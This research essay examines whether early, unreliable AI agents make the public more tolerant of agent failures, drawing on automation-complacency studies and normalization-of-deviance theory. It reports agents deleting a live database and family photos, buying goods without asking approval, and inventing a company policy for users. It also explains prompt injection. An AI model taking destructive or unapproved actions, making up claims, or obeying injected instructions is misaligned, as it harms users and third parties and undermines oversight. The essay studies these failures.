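# Do early, unreliable AI agents make the public more tolerant of agent failures?

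## What it means for a public to tolerate agent failures

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying, sending, editing or deleting things. Companies have offered agents to ordinary customers since about the start of 2025, and those early agents failed often. People might get used to these failures, watch agents less closely and ask less of the companies that make them. Or they might lose patience, stop using agents and press for stricter rules. Their response will affect how much later agents do unsupervised.

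In early 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He wrote in a column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, that the agent bought a dozen for about US$31 while he was away from his computer. A chatbot given the same request could at worst have given him bad advice about where to shop.

### How an agent's failure differs from a wrong answer

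When a chatbot misreads a request, the user gets a poor answer. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent making the same mistake may open files the user never meant to expose, use up a paid allowance or delete work that nobody can recover. The user also sees less of what an agent does. An agent asked to fix a bug can read the code, edit it, test it and save the result under the user's credentials before anyone looks at it.

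*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents by how much the system did between one moment of human involvement and the next. It uses a wider definition of "agent" that includes chatbots and voice assistants, and its baseline is the 453 incidents in which the user was involved at every step. In one high-autonomy case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, a desktop agent asked to tidy up removed a folder holding about fifteen years of family photographs, and its user could not see which files it was removing. In a third, an agent testing a booking system took a stranger off a waiting list and could not put that person back. In 60 incidents people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. The incidents come from two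 databases built largely on press reports, so they illustrate well the forms that failures take but are a poor guide to how common each form is.

The person on the waiting list never chose the agent and gained nothing from it. Many members of the public are in that position, and there is no reason to assume that they become more patient as users do.

Tolerance here means accepting the same kind of failure more readily than before. The comparison has to be between similar failures because failures differ so much in the harm they do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual average success rate for agents because it counts a formatting error and a deleted file as the same event. Comparing people's reactions to different failures risks a similar mistake. Someone who shrugs at a clumsy calendar entry in 2026 isn't necessarily more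 tolerant than someone who was furious about a lost database in 2025.

### From failures to looser rules, or to stricter ones

The claim that early agents breed tolerance is really a chain of several claims, and each link could break.

The process begins with early release. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI called its agent a research preview, warned that it "may make mistakes" and said that feedback from early users would be vital to improving it. OpenAI also wrote that Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. A request to approve one action before the agent takes it is called a permission prompt. Fowler did not get one before the agent bought his eggs. When users see failures like this, they predict worse performance from agents. They keep using the agents because they are still useful, and they check them less as the failures become familiar.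 Eventually norms and rules loosen too. Letting an agent act alone comes to seem ordinary, and its maker faces weaker demands for approval steps, warnings or compensation.

Something similar to that last step happens inside organisations. Sociologists use the term *normalization of deviance* for when a practice that breaks safety norms comes to count as normal because disaster repeatedly fails to follow. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells the standard case, the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had documented erosion of the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, but each flight that returned safely made the next one easier to approve, until the shuttle was lost in 1986. The paper adds that a young technology has no mature standard to measure against, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. But its subject is companies,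 which have launch schedules and chains of command, so applying it to the public is an analogy. If the analogy holds, small failures that do little harm should build more tolerance than spectacular ones.

Early failures may instead lead to distrust, then withdrawal, then stricter rules. Signs of this are also easy to find. When a support agent at Cursor, a maker of coding software, invented a company policy, customers complained in public and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, according to Wang and colleagues. Amazon tightened its review requirements after its coding agent Kiro took a cloud service offline for about thirteen hours, but that was at least the second such disruption in a matter of months. There is also a psychological reason to expect rejection. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier research in which people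 who believed that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all lost more trust than others after an error.

Both chains could happen at once, in different people or even in the same person. For example, someone could keep using an agent at work and also vote for a law against it.

The step from lower expectations to less checking looks like the weakest link in the tolerance chain, because a person who expects an agent to fail has a reason to check it more. Ma and colleagues analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and found accounts of this. Repeated failure rarely ended use, but people stopped counting on the agent to behave the same way twice. Some also went back to verifying its work themselves, because a run that had done nothing looked the same as a finished one. Something else has to reduce checking,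 perhaps the tedium of the checks, failures too minor to bother about, or long stretches without failures.

### Expecting a failure and excusing it

An expectation is a person's prediction of what an agent will do, including how often it will fail. A standard is what the person thinks the agent or its maker ought to do, regardless of that prediction. A commuter may expect the 8:10 train to be late and still be just as angry with the railway when it is. If surveys find that people now expect agents to make mistakes, that doesn't by itself show whether people excuse those mistakes.

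Philosophers and social scientists who study norms make the same distinction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), *empirical expectations* are beliefs about what people will do, and *personal normative beliefs* are beliefs about what they ought to do. *Normative expectations* are beliefs about what *other people* think ought to be done, and often only these beliefs about others affect behaviour. So a user who privately thinks agents should be supervised might still leave one unsupervised because everyone else seems to find that acceptable. Norms can also change quickly, and in either direction. For example, smoking in public without asking went from normal to unacceptable.

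Expectations and standards are separate, then, but one may pull on the other. The most useful account of how comes from marketing. Zeithaml, Berry and Parasuraman (1993), in *The Nature and Determinants of Customer Expectations of Service*, held sixteen focus groups in five American cities with customers of insurers, hotels, repair firms and truck-rental companies. They distinguished three levels of service:

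- *predicted* service, what customers think they are likely to get;
- *adequate* service, the least they will accept;
- *desired* service, what they hope for, a blend of what can be and what should be.

The *zone of tolerance* is the gap between desired service and adequate service, the minimum a customer will accept. In Zeithaml and colleagues' model, when customers predict poor service, the adequate level drops and the zone widens, as in the tolerance chain. Desired service hardly moves, and when it does, it tends to rise with experience. People who settle for a bad agent may therefore want a good one as much as ever, and their minimum could rise again once a better product appears. Zeithaml and colleagues propose that customers who believe they could get better service elsewhere have a higher minimum, while those with few options accept less.

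The same model also allows for failures to make people less tolerant. Trouble with a service can raise the adequate level. One car-repair customer described being understanding the first time but "more impatient the second time around". Customers also seemed less forgiving of broken promises and errors than of other shortcomings, and for some attributes the zone of tolerance may shrink to nothing. On this account, people would be least forgiving of failures such as an agent skipping a promised permission prompt. Zeithaml and colleagues drew their propositions from group discussions and left them for others to test, and none of their customers was dealing with software that acts by itself.

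### Use, supervision and the standard for makers

Trust is the attitude of being willing to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain, and reliance is the behaviour of depending on it. They usually go together, but a person can rely on a system without trusting it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a medical student who laughed off a figure that a chatbot had made up while advising him on investments. He kept using the chatbot, but said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." A researcher would therefore be wrong to take his continued use as a sign of trust.

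Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. Identifying it requires a benchmark for how much checking would be right, and Merritt and colleagues note that some researchers want to define complacency by that comparison alone, whether or not an accident has occurred. Complacency also differs from trust, since a busy person may stop watching a system they distrust because they have other work to do. Checking a very reliable system less can be sensible, so a fall in checking counts as complacency only if the failures and the harm they cause warrant more checking. The right amount therefore depends heavily on the job. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably the tenth may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

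Tolerance can show in three places, and evidence about one of them is often presented as evidence about all three.

| Outcome | What researchers can observe | If tolerance grows | If rejection grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Whether people go on giving agents tasks | They return after a failure | They quit, or hand over fewer tasks |
| Supervision | How closely people check and approve what agents do | They check less than the failure rate warrants | They check more and keep permission prompts on |
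| Standard | What people think agents and makers ought to be held to | They blame makers less and accept looser rules | They blame makers more and want stricter rules |

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failed delegation, includes a question on how likely people were to delegate similar tasks again after a failure they had experienced, and a matching question about failures they only imagined. These are good questions about willingness to use agents, but someone could answer "very likely" to either and still intend to watch every click and demand a refund.

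### What would prove the claim

The decisive finding would be that people who have experienced earlier agent failures judge the same new failure more leniently than people who have not, with product quality held fixed. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to spend several months with an agent that fails at a known rate, an agent that almost never fails, or no agent. Everyone would then receive the same new agent, which would make the same mistake for all of them, such as an unrequested purchase of US$30. The researchers would record who keeps using it, who checks its next task, and what each person thinks the maker owes. The group without an agent is needed because people used to near-perfect service might react harshly out of surprise, which would make those used to failures look lenient by comparison.

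A cheaper alternative would be to ask comparable samples of the public every year about the same failure, described in the same words. Nobody has tracked a public in either way since the first agents appeared. The available evidence comes from studies that hold only some of these things constant. Three confounds can make a public look more tolerant than it is.

Agents improve over time, so a fall in complaints about unauthorised purchases may only mean that there are fewer such purchases. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models broke the constraints set for them markedly less often. But over about two years of releases, other aspects of reliability improved far less than accuracy did, and models that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Newer agents have since replaced the ones they tested, but the difficulty remains for anyone studying tolerance, because people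 who check a better agent less may just be adjusting correctly to its improvement.

Disappointed users leave, so researchers who study only the people who kept using a product after it failed will get biased results, a problem called survivor selection. Those who stay are the ones who minded the failures least, so average patience among users can rise without anyone becoming more patient. Forum posts about an agent are prone to this bias, since someone who uninstalls the agent in the first week has little reason to keep writing about it.

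**The benefits of use grow.** A person may put up with the same failure because the agent now does more for them, so use can stay high even if their standards haven't changed. Beacock and colleagues, several of them at Google, spent time with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and found that errors seldom changed the habits of those who felt that AI had made them more capable. One business owner's chatbot kept promising her a presentation for investors, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself and kept using the chatbot because she credited it with much larger improvements in her life, including her escape from a religious cult. Her continued use reflects the chatbot's overall value to her and doesn't show whether she excused the failure. To find that out, someone would have to ask her what the company behind the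 chatbot owed her for having to make the slides herself.

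## Why early failures might lower standards or provoke rejection

Marketing, the sociology of accidents and the psychology of risk each have a theory of what happens when people live with repeated failure. These theories come from studies of flu vaccinations, space shuttles and small gambles, so applying them to AI agents is extrapolation. In some of the theories, people keep the same standard but are less disappointed by each failure, while in others their standard changes.

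### Disappointment depends on what people expected

Expectation-confirmation theory holds that customers judge a product against what they expected of it. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, Oliver (1980) proposed that satisfaction depends on the customer's expectation and on *disconfirmation*, the gap between that expectation and the product's performance. Satisfaction then affects whether the customer intends to buy again. A two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu shot supported the model.

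In the theory's simplest form, satisfaction equals performance minus expectation. If an agent completes fourteen of twenty errands, it falls five short for a user who expected nineteen, but only one short for a user who expected fifteen. If unreliable early agents lead people to expect fifteen, later failures will bother them less even if the agents never improve. By the same logic, a company that promises a nearly flawless agent makes each failure more disappointing to its users.

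The simple form of the theory implies that a person who expects terrible service and gets it has no reason to be disappointed, but Santos and Boote pointed out in 2003 that such a person is unlikely to be satisfied. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, a reference page for information systems researchers, describes a long debate over this problem. Researchers have therefore tried comparing results with other standards, including what customers desire, what they think is fair and what they have experienced with earlier products.

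Public tolerance of an agent's failures depends heavily on what people compare the agent with. If they compare it with what they want, low expectations do little to protect its maker from their dissatisfaction, especially if desires hardly fall, as Zeithaml and colleagues thought. If they compare it with earlier products, almost any later agent will look good next to the bad agents of 2025.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, Tse and Wilton (1988) found that perceived performance affected satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expectation and disconfirmation. So the user who expected fifteen completed errands is less unhappy than the one who expected nineteen, but both would be happier with an agent that completed all twenty.

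A company may be able to reduce customers' dissatisfaction with failures without lowering their expectations. In *Don't try harder*, Mikolon, Quaiser and Wieseke ran a field experiment with 1,254 airline customers on "customer inoculation", which prepares customers for service failures before any happen. It reduced the drop in satisfaction when service failed, without harming satisfaction when there was no failure. A notice that an AI agent "may make mistakes" might work in a similar way, though the experiment didn't involve AI agents.

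These studies measured satisfaction, which bears more on whether people keep using a product than on the standard they hold its maker to.

### How anomalies become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process in which the standard does move. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the normalization of deviance, and Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, explains how she arrived at it. She began by looking for misconduct at NASA. Thirteen months in, she discovered that actions which the official inquiry had called rule violations were in fact what NASA's rules required. She then reconstructed every decision about the shuttle's booster rockets from 1977 to 1985 and found the same sequence repeating:

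1. Engineers found damage to the seals after a flight, a signal of potential danger.
2. They officially acknowledged the danger.
3. They reviewed the evidence, using tests and calculations.
4. They officially reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

The original design predicted no damage. But once engineers had accepted some damage and the next flight had returned safely, they compared new damage with what they had accepted before. Each step was small and well documented. Vaughan calls the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

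The engineers missed the trend because the warning signals were mixed, weak or routine. Signals were mixed when, for example, a damaged flight was followed by a repair and then by several clean flights. They were weak when the damage seemed to come from conditions that were unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, it became routine and seemed less important. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, adds that sudden damage, or damage on every flight from a common cause, could have shaken the engineers' belief that the risk was acceptable. If agents follow the same pattern, people will get used to scattered mistakes that each seem to have their own explanation, but not to a burst of failures with one obvious cause.

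Two further conditions kept the process going at NASA. Engineers routinely made compromises between safety, cost and schedule, so flying with a known flaw did not feel like wrongdoing. Information also lost detail as it moved up the organisation. The top-level review covered engineers' day-long arguments in two pages and ten minutes. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy* because it hid how serious the problem was without anyone deciding to hide it.

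The theory of normalization of deviance was built on NASA and may not apply to the public. Astronomy magazine reports that Vaughan herself describes it as an organizational phenomenon. In the *Challenger* case, the public was outside the process and was shocked to learn what insiders had come to regard as ordinary. Read strictly, the theory predicts that the staff of AI companies will become tolerant of agent failures and that the public will be furious when it finds out.

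However, Vaughan has also applied the idea to cases where nobody signs an official document. In her own research on relationships that were ending, she found the same mixed, weak and routine warning signs, which the partner being left often noticed too late. The pattern of signals therefore seems to occur outside formal organisations too. She only suggests that the concept may also explain how whole societies moved from Victorian repression of sexuality to treating its open expression as routine, and she calls the gradual acceptance of anomalies "part of all change".

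Regular users of an agent resemble the NASA engineers in some ways. They encounter each failure among many successes and can usually find a local explanation, such as a badly worded request. They also face something like structural secrecy, because they see only their own agent's failures while the company can count everyone's. People who don't use agents, such as the stranger whom an agent removed from a waiting list, experience the failures that affect them but see none of the successes. So normalization, if it happens at all, should happen mainly among users.

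The law professor Woodrow Hartzog expects this normalization to go further. AIGG's *Creeping in* quotes three statements from him: that industry will take everything it can in developing AI, that "we will get used to it", and that all this will be for our benefit. Hartzog calls two of them true and one a lie, and he wants lawmakers to act against "harmful normalization". He is warning about the future, and his statements don't measure how far people have already got used to anything.

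### Trusting an agent because nothing has gone wrong

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI systems in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes and endorses in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The essay focuses mainly on *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that an agent reading it follows the attacker instead of its user. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let AI output trigger consequential actions even though models don't reliably follow instructions. Because nothing bad happens most of the time, companies relax or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

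This reasoning is worse than NASA's in one respect, because agents can face attackers. A safe shuttle flight was at least some evidence of how the seals behaved under that flight's conditions, but a thousand safe tasks are very little evidence of how an agent will handle prompt injection if no attacker has tried it yet. The number of attackers may also grow as agents gain access to more money and data.

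Rehberger's version also differs from Vaughan's. In Willison's summary, deviance means ignoring safety protocols and getting away with it. Schneier used the term in much the same way in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* in 2016, for flagrant violations by people who know better. Vaughan's engineers, by contrast, followed the rules and believed that flying was safe. Reminding people of the rules may help if they are knowingly breaking them, but it does little for people whose idea of what is normal has shifted without their noticing.

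Rehberger writes about vendors and organisations, but a private user could go through something similar. Someone who approves every action for a month without incident may switch off the permission prompts, having learned mainly that nobody attacked the agent that month. The user would then supervise the agent less, but might still hold the company to the same standard. Willison asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until a headline-grabbing case causes real economic harm, which implies that a sufficiently visible disaster could reverse the process.

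### Rare disasters and personal experience

Psychologists have studied a related problem with simple gambles. In a typical experiment, some people learn what two buttons on a screen pay by clicking each one many times, while others read a description of the same odds. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds take the certain loss, while most who learn by clicking take the gamble, as if the large loss were less likely than it is. Psychologists call this difference the *description–experience gap*.

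According to Hertwig and Wulff, a meta-analysis found that the gap averaged 18.7 percentage points when people chose between a risky and a safe option, and 7 points when both options were risky. One cause is that people rely on small samples, in which rare events often don't appear. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent does serious damage in one task out of 200. After fifty tasks each, about 78% of its users will not have seen it happen.

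Early agents made many of their ordinary mistakes too often for this effect to apply. A user whose agent fails at one errand in four will notice within a week. The gap applies to rare, serious failures, such as a deleted archive, and predicts that users will guard against them too little. Users could become even less careful as agents improve, because each person will see fewer serious failures. The gap also predicts that people who know agents only from the news will give these failures too much weight. This difference would fit the finding that experienced users rate agent failures as less severe.

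People neglect rare bad outcomes somewhat less when those outcomes are severe. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023), Mason, Ludvig and colleagues had 250 students choose repeatedly between doors that won or lost points. The students took the gamble 91% of the time when its rare bad outcome was a missed win, and 79% of the time when it was the worst loss in the game. Extreme outcomes are easier to remember, but rarity had a much stronger effect in this experiment.

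Warnings don't reliably fix the problem either. Hertwig and Wulff report that a warning influences people more when it comes before their first decision than after a series of safe experiences. So if a company publishes a frank account of an agent's dangers after a year of successful use, its most experienced customers may pay the least attention.

Experience can also make people overcautious. After a very bad outcome, a person may avoid the activity and so never learn that it is usually safe. Researchers call this the *hot-stove effect*, after the cat that sat on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. The caution may fade when avoiding the activity isn't practical. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who drove more cautiously for at least two months after a severe collision, then partly returned to their old habits in the third month. They also cite research on 1,300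 settlements in which the second generation became less wary of floods and people moved back towards the river.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) summarises experiments in which people became less sensitive to a rare event over the next three or so choices, then more sensitive, with a peak about twelve to fifteen choices later. A study that measures users' caution only once after an agent's failure could therefore be misleading.

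### Failures lower trust in a simple model

A small model shows what these theories need to add before failures can produce tolerance. Let *T* be a user's trust in an agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each task the user updates it:

*T*(next) = *T* + *a*(outcome − *T*)

The outcome is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *a* sets how far a single task moves trust. Suppose *a* is 0.1 after a success and 0.3 after a failure, so trust is easier to lose than to gain. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of agent users.

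At a trust of 0.75, one failure takes the user down to 0.525, and it takes about six successes in a row to get back. Over many tasks, average trust settles where the expected gains from successes balance the expected losses from failures. If *p* is the share of tasks that succeed, this happens when

0.1*p*(1 − *T*) = 0.3(1 − *p*)*T*

Average trust ends up at 0.75 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and 0.33 for one that succeeds 60% of the time. Trust is lower than reliability in both cases because failures count for more than successes.

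In this model, failures never raise trust. After long use, people trust a bad agent less than they would a good one, so any increase in tolerance would have to come from something outside the model.

One possible explanation is that early failures change people's reference point. A failure removes 30% of remaining trust, so trust falls by 0.225 when it starts at 0.75 but only by about 0.10 when it starts at 0.33. Distrustful users react more calmly because they have less trust to lose, much as expectation-confirmation theory would predict. An observer could easily mistake this calm for forgiveness. People who expect automation to be perfect have the most trust to lose, which is one explanation for algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err.

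Another possibility is that the benefit of using the agent grows. Suppose that users treat their trust, *T*, as the chance of success and delegate a task when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. When *T* is 0.33, the benefit of a success has to be more than twice the harm of a failure. If the agent becomes able to do sufficiently valuable work, the user will start delegating to it again, even if their trust hasn't risen and their standard hasn't dropped.

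The remaining possible explanation is a lower standard, as in Vaughan's account. The model does not include what users think a company owes them, and more data on trust would not reveal it.

The model also gives reason to doubt that early failures have a lasting effect. Suppose an agent improves from 60% reliability to 90%. Average trust starts at 0.33 and reaches about 0.72 after twenty more tasks, close to the 0.75 of someone who never used the bad version. But trust recovers only if people keep using the agent. Someone who quits when trust drops below 0.5 gets no more evidence and stays distrustful, as in the hot-stove effect. Two failures in a row are enough to lower trust from 0.75 to below 0.5. On these assumptions, the lasting effect of bad early agents would be continued rejection by the people who quit.

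### Helping society adapt, or training it to accept defects

OpenAI has defended early release for years as *iterative deployment*. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand AI, "personally experience the benefits and downsides" and put regulation in place while the stakes are relatively low. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this approach with the company's earlier decision to hold back its GPT-2 model, and argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In *Ten years*, chief executive Sam Altman calls the strategy one of the company's best decisions ever. *Our principles*, from 2026, repeats that society has to contend with each new level of capability and that this takes time, but adds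 that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy.

OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A limit on how powerful future systems should be doesn't address whether a company should sell an agent that often gets errands wrong.

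Some evidence suggests that experience teaches people things that descriptions don't. Hertwig and Wulff describe an experiment in which students who used a tool to repeatedly draw possible returns on an investment estimated the chance of a loss more accurately than students who had read a description. But the tool drew on a full history of returns and showed the whole distribution as it built up, while an ordinary user of an AI agent sees only a small and possibly lucky sample of what it can do.

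Matteo Wong (2025) argued against releasing unreliable AI in *The Entire Internet Is Reverting to Beta*, a June article for The Atlantic. Wong compared generative AI to a car that occasionally accelerates instead of braking and a tap that occasionally runs boiling instead of cold. Nobody would accept either, because working most of the time isn't good enough for something people rely on heavily. Wong worried that AI tools may be wrong too rarely for people to throw them out, but too often for people to trust them fully. A Bucknell University blog post about the article summed up people's reaction to errors as "Oh yeah, it hallucinates. Oh well," and concluded that people are growing used to mediocrity.

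Wong's comparison works best for tasks that people can't check. A user can read a draft email before sending it, but can't check boiling water that way. Wong also noted, in a passage that the research blog beSpacific reproduced, that billions of people now meet AI in search, email and shopping without looking for it. Zeithaml and colleagues expected customers with few alternatives to accept less. Some of what looks like tolerance may therefore be resignation, and it could disappear once people have a real alternative.

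OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also uses cars as an example, pointing out that they became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, such as seatbelts. Seatbelts are an example of people demanding more from a product as they got to know it. If agents follow that path, experience with their failures should raise standards.

OpenAI expects people to adapt to agents by learning what they can do and writing suitable rules, while its critics expect people to adapt by no longer minding the failures. The critics' best argument comes from Vaughan's work. NASA's engineers knew that a booster failure could be catastrophic, but they came to accept booster damage because it grew in small steps and earlier flights had returned safely. Releasing agents gradually could likewise expose people to a long series of failures that each seem acceptable. OpenAI can reply that holding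 agents back until they are reliable would leave people with no experience of them when much more powerful systems arrive.

Altman has also asked for acceptance openly, saying in October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, lists misuse, scams and hacks among the harms he had in mind, so the remark wasn't mainly about agents making mistakes. Still, a public that agreed with his argument would be deciding to accept some harm, whereas the engineers in Vaughan's account lowered their standard without deciding to or noticing.

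Several observations would help to tell healthy adaptation from training in low standards:

| What researchers could observe | If early release helps society adapt | If it trains people to accept defects |
|---|---|---|
| Users' estimates of how often agents do serious harm | They get more accurate with experience | They fall below the real rate after a run of safe tasks |
| Which tasks users stop checking | Mostly those where mistakes are cheap and reversible | Risky tasks as well as safe ones |
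| Demands on makers after small failures | People ask for better safeguards and compensation | People ask for less each time |
| Reactions when a more reliable agent appears | People stop excusing the old failures | People go on excusing them |

Both sides expect people to keep using agents, so continued use would not settle the matter. A new law would settle it only if researchers knew who had wanted it. Users might have pushed for it because of what they had learned, or people who had never used an agent might have done so after reading about a disaster.

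## Laboratory studies of people monitoring automation that fails

The theories differ on whether repeated failures make people watch a machine more closely or less. Psychologists have studied this in laboratories since the early 1990s, mostly with simulated cockpits and control rooms. In most of these experiments, people who have seen an automated system fail check it more carefully afterwards, the opposite of what the tolerance chain requires.

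### The standard experiment

In these studies, a participant does one or two jobs by hand while an automated system does another. The system sometimes fails, and the participant has to notice and step in. The experimenters set how often the system fails and count how many failures the participant catches.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used this design in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either high or low throughout. For the others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

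After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine caught far fewer of its failures than participants with a variable one. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that people caught more than 70% of malfunctions when they monitored the systems by hand, but substantially fewer when automation did the monitoring and they had the other two jobs to do. When watching the automation was their only job, they caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. So people could spot the failures, but they looked less when other work needed their attention.

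The automation doesn't have to be especially reliable to have this effect. Later researchers found it again with a routine that consistently caught 87.5% of malfunctions. Merritt and colleagues add that two attempts to fix the problem by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen failed.

### Why frequent failures should make people watch more

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Because people use AI agents largely so they can do something else at the same time, their situation is closer to that of the participants with several tasks.

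People usually become more complacent as automation becomes more reliable. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. If agents have the same effect, people should have watched the error-prone agents of 2025 fairly closely, and complacency should become more of a danger as agents improve. An agent's successes would lead users to relax, and early failures would delay this.

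Two experiments complicate this. In the one that Merritt and colleagues cite, people caught fewer failures than they did when working by hand, even when the automation was unreliable. In the 1993 experiment, participants whose automation had constant reliability did worse as a group than those whose automation varied, even though for some of them it was constantly poor. People may therefore get used to a steady rate of failure even when it is high. An agent that fails about equally often every week could make its users less watchful than one that works well in March and badly in April.

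### Failures met in training

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology has tested whether experiencing failures changes how people check automation. Participants look after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests a repair. Participants can verify the diagnosis by clicking on hidden readings to reveal them, so the researchers know which readings each person opened.

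In one of the group's experiments, the aid gave some trainees false diagnoses, while others only heard that it might. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) found that the trainees who had experienced false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but didn't look at the readings any more often when the aid reported no fault.

Bahner and colleagues then studied what happens when the aid fails to report a fault. They warned 24 engineering students that it could fail. For half of the students, it also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed this fault too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault three faults later, 22% and 18% failed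 to notice, apparently because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first miss.

However, students who had learned not to rely on the alarm still believed the aid's diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the last fault, about three-quarters of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Similarly, someone whose agent once booked a hotel for the wrong date may check every date from then on but never ask what personal details the agent is sending to the hotel.

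Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether the effect of a failure wears off. Half of their 88 engineering students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. All of the students then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not yet seen a failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Whether students had seen 5 or 20 correct diagnoses made no significant difference. These are small numbers, but in the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure also opened more of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis (97.4%, compared with 92.0% for the others).

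Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, while checking stayed close to perfect for the whole session. So if surveys found that trust in agents had returned to an earlier level, that would not show that people had also gone back to checking less.

A second failure lowered trust less than a first one did. This could be an early sign of tolerance, but these students had been checking almost everything up to that point, so any tolerance affected their trust but not how much they checked.

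Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about training, concluding in their review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of weighing all the available information. The Berlin experiments suggest that direct experience of failure reduces the problem, mainly for the kind of failure people have experienced.

### Checks that miss the error

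In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students one of three versions of the aid, while 14 others worked without an aid. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Students who caught it slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who followed the aid spent no longer on these readings than on ordinary ones. In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation after the final diagnosis and asked what the students had just seen. Of the five students who had opened all the necessary readings and still followed the wrong advice, four could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

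The version of the aid most like an AI agent carried out the whole repair itself once the student approved it. Students using this version ordered a correct repair in about 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for students using the other two versions. For the most complicated faults, students using the agent-like version also skipped more of the steps needed to verify the diagnosis. These steps involved adjusting the system and watching its response, which took more effort than opening a reading.

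This suggests that approval counts can be a misleading measure of supervision. A user may read and approve every permission prompt without taking in what the agent is about to do. The quality of checking could decline for months while the amount stayed the same.

### Failures that stay hidden

The students in Bahner and colleagues' training knew about the aid's failures because the experimenter reviewed their performance after every 20-minute unit. Users of agents rarely get such a review, and the lack of feedback may matter a great deal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked to AI assistants that gave good or bad advice. People adjusted to the quality of the advice only when they received explicit feedback on the right answers. Without it, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive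 as one that had been right every time.

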